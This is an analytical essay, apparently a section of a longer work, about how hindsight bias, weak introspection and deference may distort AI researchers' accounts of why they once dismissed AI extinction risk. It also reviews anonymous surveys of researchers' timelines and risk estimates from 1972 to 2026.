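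Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more predictable. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others did so after reading which outcome had supposedly happened. In one group, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Telling students an outcome raised its estimated chance in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

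Fischhoff then told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it, so they could hardly set the knowledge aside. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. For things they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

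Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may not be entirely independent. But the case for hindsight bias no longer depends on one experiment. According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), more than 800 papers had discussed it by then, and researchers had found it in settings as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

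Because AI has advanced quickly, hindsight bias should make researchers who changed their minds remember their old timelines as shorter than they were. Hinton's and Bengio's memories of their forecasts don't show this bias. Hinton remembers roughly the dates he gave at the time, and Bengio remembers a longer timeline than the one on record.

Hindsight may have affected what the researchers think they should have noticed. Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each sentence of the description was. One sentence reported that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won thought this mattered a lot, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. Russell's book and Krueger's emails may look like unmistakable warnings to Bengio now for the same reason. Fischhoff warned that people caught unprepared would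 "berate" themselves for ignoring what seemed likely in hindsight, and Bengio's criticism of himself may be partly unfair for that reason.

Hindsight also affects readers of old interviews. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome guessed how likely other students, who didn't know it, had thought it was. Their guesses were too high by 8.7 points on average. Ng's remark about Mars sounds less reasonable after ChatGPT than it did in 2015. But hindsight can distort only our judgment of how foreseeable the progress was, because nobody yet knows how the danger will turn out.

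### Four identical pairs of stockings

Even someone who remembers a belief perfectly may be wrong about its cause. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Another study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found that people favoured the right-hand side without knowing it.

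Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and sounds like a reason. A shopper who chooses a pair of stockings because it is on the right may instead credit its quality, since she knows that people choose stockings for quality and has never heard of anyone choosing them for their position.

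The researchers admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. They also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies don't measure how often people are wrong in general. Some of the older evidence they relied on now looks weaker. Part of it came from experiments in which people acted against their own beliefs and then adjusted those beliefs to fit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how 39 laboratories tested the standard version of that experiment with nearly 4,900 participants, and the results raised doubts about it.

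The most serious challenge to Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism is a recent study by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant, so people seem to know something about their own decisions that others can't work out from watching. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that earlier studies of this sort mostly found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

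Both results can be right, because the participants who chose homes had the nine features in front of them and knew they were supposed to weigh them. The shoppers did not know that position was a factor. On this evidence, Hinton can probably say whether he gave more weight to the date or to the difficulty of control. He is less likely to know whether a conversation at a conference affected the date he had in mind. He was also looking back over years, whereas Morris and colleagues questioned people straight after the task.

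The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that its critics confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared pairs of stockings and chose one without knowing what made it appeal to her. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help settle whether AI researchers know why they once dismissed the risk, because that question is about causes.

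A vivid memory of an event doesn't guarantee that a person knows how it affected them, either. Peter White, a critic of Nisbett and Wilson, had proposed that people report causes more accurately when they remember the events well. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports a reanalysis of his data that found no evidence for this. Bengio may remember exactly how he felt when he played with his grandson in January 2023 and still be wrong about how much that feeling changed his mind.

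### "Every way we knew how"

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied an influence closer to the one at issue among AI researchers. In one experiment, people overheard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room. The more people who could hear it, the less likely any one of them was to help. Latané and Darley repeated the finding in many settings, and in each experiment they asked participants whether the presence of others had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson quote them as writing that they asked "every way we knew how", and the participants kept saying that it had not.

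Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they left a stranger in distress because other people did. But Latané and Darley also described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part and so had nothing to be ashamed of. These people also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. It doesn't seem to occur to most of us that other people affect us in this way. However, the denials all come from one research programme, and people who have a few minutes to react may be less aware of an influence than scientists who have years to think.

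A researcher who deferred to colleagues about AI would have had trouble noticing it. Colleagues usually influence one another's views on extinction indirectly, by laughing at a question, changing the subject or not mentioning it for years, and the researcher comes away feeling that the danger is remote. Later, that feeling is easier to remember than the reactions that produced it. Deference is also more embarrassing for a scientist to admit than having thought the danger was far away, because scientists are expected to think for themselves.

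### The value of a respectable reason

Suppose, for illustration, that 85 percent of the researchers who judged the risk independently would later say they dismissed it because they thought advanced AI was far away, and that 70 percent of those who followed their colleagues would say the same. The figure for followers is high because they could give this reason honestly. They did think it was far away, and they may have forgotten where they got the idea.

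Hearing a researcher give this reason should then multiply the odds that they judged independently by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2. If they seemed equally likely beforehand to have judged independently or followed others, the chance that they judged independently rises from 50 to 55 percent. All four converts gave this reason. Even if their accounts were separate pieces of evidence, and either all four judged independently or all four followed others, the odds that they judged independently would rise only by a factor of (0.85/0.70)^4, or about 2.2.

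Silence about copying others is also weak evidence of independent judgment. Suppose that 97 percent of people who judged independently and 85 percent of those who followed others would not mention copying anyone. Silence would then multiply the odds that someone judged independently by about 1.1. If followers were as unaware of others' influence as Latané and Darley's bystanders were, almost none of them would mention it, and silence would be very little evidence.

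With the same invented figures, an admission of copying is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds that a researcher followed others by five, because 15 percent of followers would make one and only 3 percent of independent researchers would. But people can also confess to influences that didn't affect them. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs unprompted, but when the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. For some words none of the influenced students admitted it, while for others more than twice as many students claimed an influence as had probably felt one.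 If 10 percent rather than 3 percent of independent researchers would wrongly say that they had followed their colleagues, an admission would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

Giving the timeline reason is also weak evidence that a researcher had considered the danger. Someone who never had could give it just as easily, because it is what people would expect a sensible person to say.

### Admissions that cost something

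Courts give extra weight to a statement against interest, meaning one that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Aaronson's remark that he "followed the lead" of his colleagues is such a statement, since it makes him look less independent than he would presumably like. He could still be mistaken, as some of the students with the word pairs were, because unflattering beliefs about oneself can also be wrong.

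Two other things Aaronson wrote strengthen his case. He remembered deciding in 2014 that experts must have had a good reason for not training a chatbot on the whole internet, which is a specific occasion when he deferred, not just a theory about his own character. And in a 2018 book review, he mentioned that AI researchers he trusted had begun to worry. He wasn't explaining a mistake at the time, so he had no reason to invent their influence. These researchers were moving him towards concern, a decade after he had followed others away from it, but the review still shows that he paid attention to what specialists thought.

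The best available evidence of influence may be remarks that people make in passing, before anyone asks them to account for an error. In 2018, for example, Bengio credited LeCun with the image of hills behind hills when he used it, so the attribution doesn't depend on his memory five years later. It doesn't prove that he took his forecast from LeCun as well.

In 2015 Hinton admitted to Bostrom, in front of a reporter, that the prospect of discovery kept him going. This is good evidence of why he kept working, because it was recorded at the time and he had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it. But it doesn't show why he thought the machines were decades away.

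Dated records prevent hindsight and fading memory from distorting an account of what somebody believed, but they don't show that the person knew the reasons for the belief. The shoppers were wrong about their reasons within moments of choosing. If Ng had picked up his view of AI from the people around him, his explanation in 2015 could have been just as wrong as one he gave today. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing the choices of many people, not by questioning shoppers more carefully. To detect deference among AI researchers in the same way, someone would have had to compare researchers who knew their colleagues' opinions with similar researchers who didn't.

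### The pull of a good conversion story

Researchers who changed their minds may also exaggerate how blind they were to the risk. Suddenly seeing a risk they had missed entirely makes a better story than having doubts, setting them aside and returning to them. Hofstadter's 2023 interview may make his fear sound more recent than it was, and Bengio's recollections play down his email debate with Krueger.

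Bengio also has a practical reason to tell the story this way. He would like the colleagues who disagree with him to change their minds, and "I was wrong in the way that you are wrong" is more persuasive, and kinder, than "you are wrong". This also makes his remark about "hiding behind the belief" a doubtful example of a statement against interest. Admitting this would have gone against his interests in 2019, but by 2026 he was running a safety nonprofit and talking to an interviewer who shared his concern, so the admission did his cause no harm. He may well have been sincere, but his candour is weaker evidence of accuracy than it first appears.

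Repetition can then turn a simplified story into a memory. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered some of people's questionnaire answers. When people didn't notice an alteration, their later answer shifted to match it 68 percent of the time. Only 19 percent of the unaltered answers changed at all. Interviewers can alter a convert's answers without meaning to. Lovely's summary of Bengio's old timeline, for instance, left out the earliest dates Bengio had allowed for in 2019, and Bengio accepted it.

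A convert who exaggerates in this way will tend to support the view that researchers never considered the risk, or avoided thinking about it. One who gives the respectable reason will support the view that they judged for themselves. Neither has much reason to mention copying other researchers, because that would undermine an account of judging the evidence and make it harder to persuade colleagues, who would take it to mean that they were copying too.

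## What anonymous surveys show about opinion before and after 2023

An anonymous survey avoids two of the problems with testimony. It records what people believe at the time, so they don't have to recall it later, and they can say what they think without worrying about how their colleagues will react.

Collected quotations are a poor substitute for anonymous surveys. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) answered warnings from Musk and Hawking by quoting Etzioni, who thought the popular fear wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". *AI Researchers On AI Risk* countered with a list of eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. Both writers chose whom to include, and everyone they quoted was speaking publicly.

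If researchers hid their doubts in the 2010s, their anonymous answers should be gloomier than what the field's spokesmen said in public. If their calm came from a cascade, it should have collapsed once people like Hinton and Bengio disagreed, because a cascade rests on very little information.

### Early polls, 1972 to 2013

Some computer scientists took the danger seriously long before Bostrom's book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

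Long timelines were common too. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 123 people voted on how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen.

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume that such AI will someday exist, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

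| Group | Replies | 50% chance of such AI by (median) | Chance of "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18 percent is a poor guide to the field, because two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors, whose replies are more informative, gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of them put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 percent or higher.

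But most of the 100 authors didn't reply. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put off people who disliked the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the theory conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but two people are too few to represent the 71 in that group who hadn't replied. If all 71 had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for the whole group would be about 2 percent.

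### Two surveys in 2016

In 2016, Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, the field's main professional association, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Eighty of them (41 percent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

Etzioni concluded from this that few experts saw a threat, but Dafoe and Russell replied that he hadn't asked whether they did. They added that his results were consistent with Bostrom's, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also expected even human-level AI to take more than 25 years. The poll is good evidence that eminent researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but it doesn't show how dangerous they thought it would be. Anonymous respondents also don't always voice secret worries. One fellow anonymously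 likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, in a comment that Etzioni quoted and later apologised for.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers in May and June 2016 about both when AI would outperform humans and how dangerous it might be. The researchers had all published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so people like Dreyfus had less reason to refuse. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied (21 percent). Those who didn't reply had more citations and longer careers on average, but neither made much difference to people's forecasts.

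Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

That date was much earlier than those the public had been hearing. Brooks had written of centuries and Feigenbaum of eons, but researchers answering anonymously typically expected such machines within their students' lifetimes.

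Respondents also read an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent of them held both views.

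In anonymous surveys, most researchers agreed with Ng that the problem could wait, but they didn't agree that it was "a phantom".

The survey also suggests that technical evidence wasn't the only influence on forecasts. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Both groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers. Perhaps people absorbed the opinions common where they trained, but the two groups may also have understood the question differently.

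### Hidden doubts, or new ones

Many researchers privately took the danger more seriously than the best-known dismissals implied, which counts against the idea that the field had examined the risk and rejected it. But they weren't necessarily hiding a fear. Fermi was relaxed about a 10 percent chance, and a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of disaster several decades away can honestly tell a reporter that he isn't worried.

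Some respondents may not have had an opinion until they saw the question. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecast for a 50 percent chance was 45 years away for tasks and 122 years away for occupations. If respondents had already settled on a forecast, the wording shouldn't have made such a large difference.

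Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Giving "extremely bad" a separate answer box may also raise the estimate, since someone dividing 100 points among five boxes tends to put a few in each. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of extinction questions in a later survey by Grace's group.

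A survey can't show whether someone has hidden a doubt for years or formed it a minute earlier. The doubts could be new, which would fit Gates's interviews, where more than half of the researchers who hadn't heard of alignment accepted the argument within an hour.

### What researchers expected their colleagues to say

Pluralistic ignorance requires people to be wrong about one another's views, which a survey can test. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree.

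| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
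| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

These researchers sometimes misjudged one another's views badly. They expected nearly half of their colleagues to believe that scale would solve almost everything, when only one in six did. But they were much more accurate about catastrophe. More than a third of respondents thought that an AI catastrophe was plausible, and the average prediction was off by one percentage point.

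This is the best available evidence against pluralistic ignorance, at least for this branch of AI in 2022. It also makes Hendrycks's remark about "a handful of doomers" look exaggerated, although people can find a catastrophe plausible without being doomers.

An average prediction can be accurate even when individual predictions are very inaccurate. Across the whole survey, Michael and colleagues found that individual predictions were off by roughly 20 percentage points, and that the people who felt completely confident did worst. Some worried researchers could each have thought they were nearly alone, while enough others overestimated how common the worry was to keep the average accurate.

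The sample is another weakness. The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified, and 37 percent of the respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People who follow arguments there may know their colleagues' opinions unusually well. Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. The statement also covers more than loss of control, because a faulty program in a missile warning system could cause the same catastrophe.

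Krueger recalls that worried researchers began to approach him in about 2021, so by the time of the 2022 survey, colleagues may have known more about one another's fears than they did in 2015.

Another result from 2022 suggests that AI researchers may not have understood their own field's views on risk. In a survey that summer, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Fifty-nine percent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet most respondents gave AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similar. Some of them probably thought that the danger was real and that most people who worried about it were confused, though they may have been thinking of the public rather than other researchers.

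### What changed after ChatGPT

Grace's group surveyed 738 researchers between June and August 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
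| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) | Not reported | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance | Not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Chance of an extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change in 2023, and the mean fell. If the field's calm had been a fragile cascade, with researchers relying on one another's judgment, the estimates should have jumped. For example, if a researcher who put the chance at 5 percent had treated Hinton as an independent judge who is right 70 percent of the time, Hinton's warning should have raised the estimate to about 11 percent. Bengio's warning, treated the same way, should have raised it to about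 22 percent. LeCun's disagreement would have cancelled one of the warnings, leaving the estimate at about 11 percent, still above the original 5.

The median can miss small changes in opinion because people favor round numbers. Someone whose estimate rises from 4 to 6 percent may write 5 both times. But the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent probability also fell by ten percentage points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

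The apparent fall could be due to a change in who answered. Grace and colleagues surveyed different people each time, and in 2023 they added researchers who had published in four more venues, though those from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest. In 2022, 27 percent of respondents quit before the end, compared with 5 percent in 2023, so those who finished in 2022 may have been unusually interested in risk. Only 17 percent of the people contacted in 2022 took part, and 15 percent in 2023. The fall may therefore not be real, but these problems would have to be severe to hide a large rise.

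Researchers were also less calm about AI risk before 2023 than the public debate suggested. In 2013, the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, and in 2023, conference authors gave an extremely bad outcome 9 percent. The comparison is rough because only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, but the estimates barely differed even though public discussion of the subject had changed greatly. They didn't rise steadily in between, as the median in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues was 2 percent.

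Attitudes to safety research changed mostly before ChatGPT. The share of researchers who wanted to give it more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and by only two points in the following year. Zhang and colleagues had already put the share at 68 percent in 2019, though they defined safety very broadly. Such a gradual change doesn't look like a cascade breaking. More researchers may have been encountering the argument, or the subject may have been becoming respectable.

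Respondents to the question about extremely bad outcomes had to assume, however, that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so their answers are only a limited measure of how alarmed they were. A researcher who was relaxed only because the machines seemed far away could become very worried when the expected date moved closer, as Hinton did, and still give the same answer.

### The models or the pioneers

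Researchers' forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved one year closer between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence about how soon such machines might arrive, and Hinton and Bengio added a judgment about how dangerous they would be. Since researchers changed their forecasts of the date but not their estimates of the danger, the models probably influenced them more than Hinton and Bengio did.

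The two causes are hard to separate completely, because Hinton and Bengio also announced shorter timelines. A survey in the four months between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter would have helped, but Grace and colleagues didn't run one.

The shift is less clear in their questions about specific tasks. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. On average, the estimated dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A task that seemed ten years away in 2022 would typically have seemed about eight years away by the autumn of 2023, a drop of a fifth. Over the same period, the expected wait for machines that can do everything fell by more than a third, from 37 years to 24.

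If researchers had based the new date on what AI could do, their forecasts for particular tasks might have moved about as much. The excitement of that year, including the pioneers' new dates, may have influenced the general forecast. Researchers may also have reasonably changed the general forecast more because ChatGPT's most striking feature was that a single system could do so many things, which matters more to a forecast about every task than to one about laundry.

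### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 survey is still a common reference point for what AI researchers think. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used it as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 language models.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. In May and June the institute asked the panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

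Those figures can't be compared directly with Grace's 5 percent, because the panels and outcomes differ. A loss of control that killed nobody wouldn't count, for example. But the figures show that experts can connect the speed of progress with the danger. If Grace's respondents had made the same connection, shortening their timelines by 13 years should have raised their estimates of the danger at least a little.

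Survey results can depend much more on who is asked than on the year. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same extinction question as researchers had in 2023. The researchers' median was 5 percent, while the audience's was between 40 and 60 percent before the event began. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters with views common in the AI safety community, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Surveys of AI researchers may lean the other way because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns, they could over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

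### Whether the alarm of 2023 was copied

People who signed the open letters could easily imitate others, because they could see which famous people had already signed. Within two days, Schneier regretted signing. Surveys can't show whether the leaders influenced one another, because any answers they gave couldn't be picked out from thousands of anonymous ones. By Bengio's account, he and Hinton reached their conclusions separately.

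The surveys show little sign of new alarm among ordinary researchers, and therefore little sign that alarm spread from person to person. The share who blamed other people's concerns largely or entirely on misunderstandings fell only from 59 percent to 55 percent. In 2023, seven months after the pause letter, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace, and 39 percent chose a faster one.

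If imitation helped the open letters spread, it probably affected what people were willing to say more than what they believed. A researcher who had privately given extinction a 5 percent chance since 2016 could have signed the statement in May 2023 with the same estimate, because signing now seemed safe.
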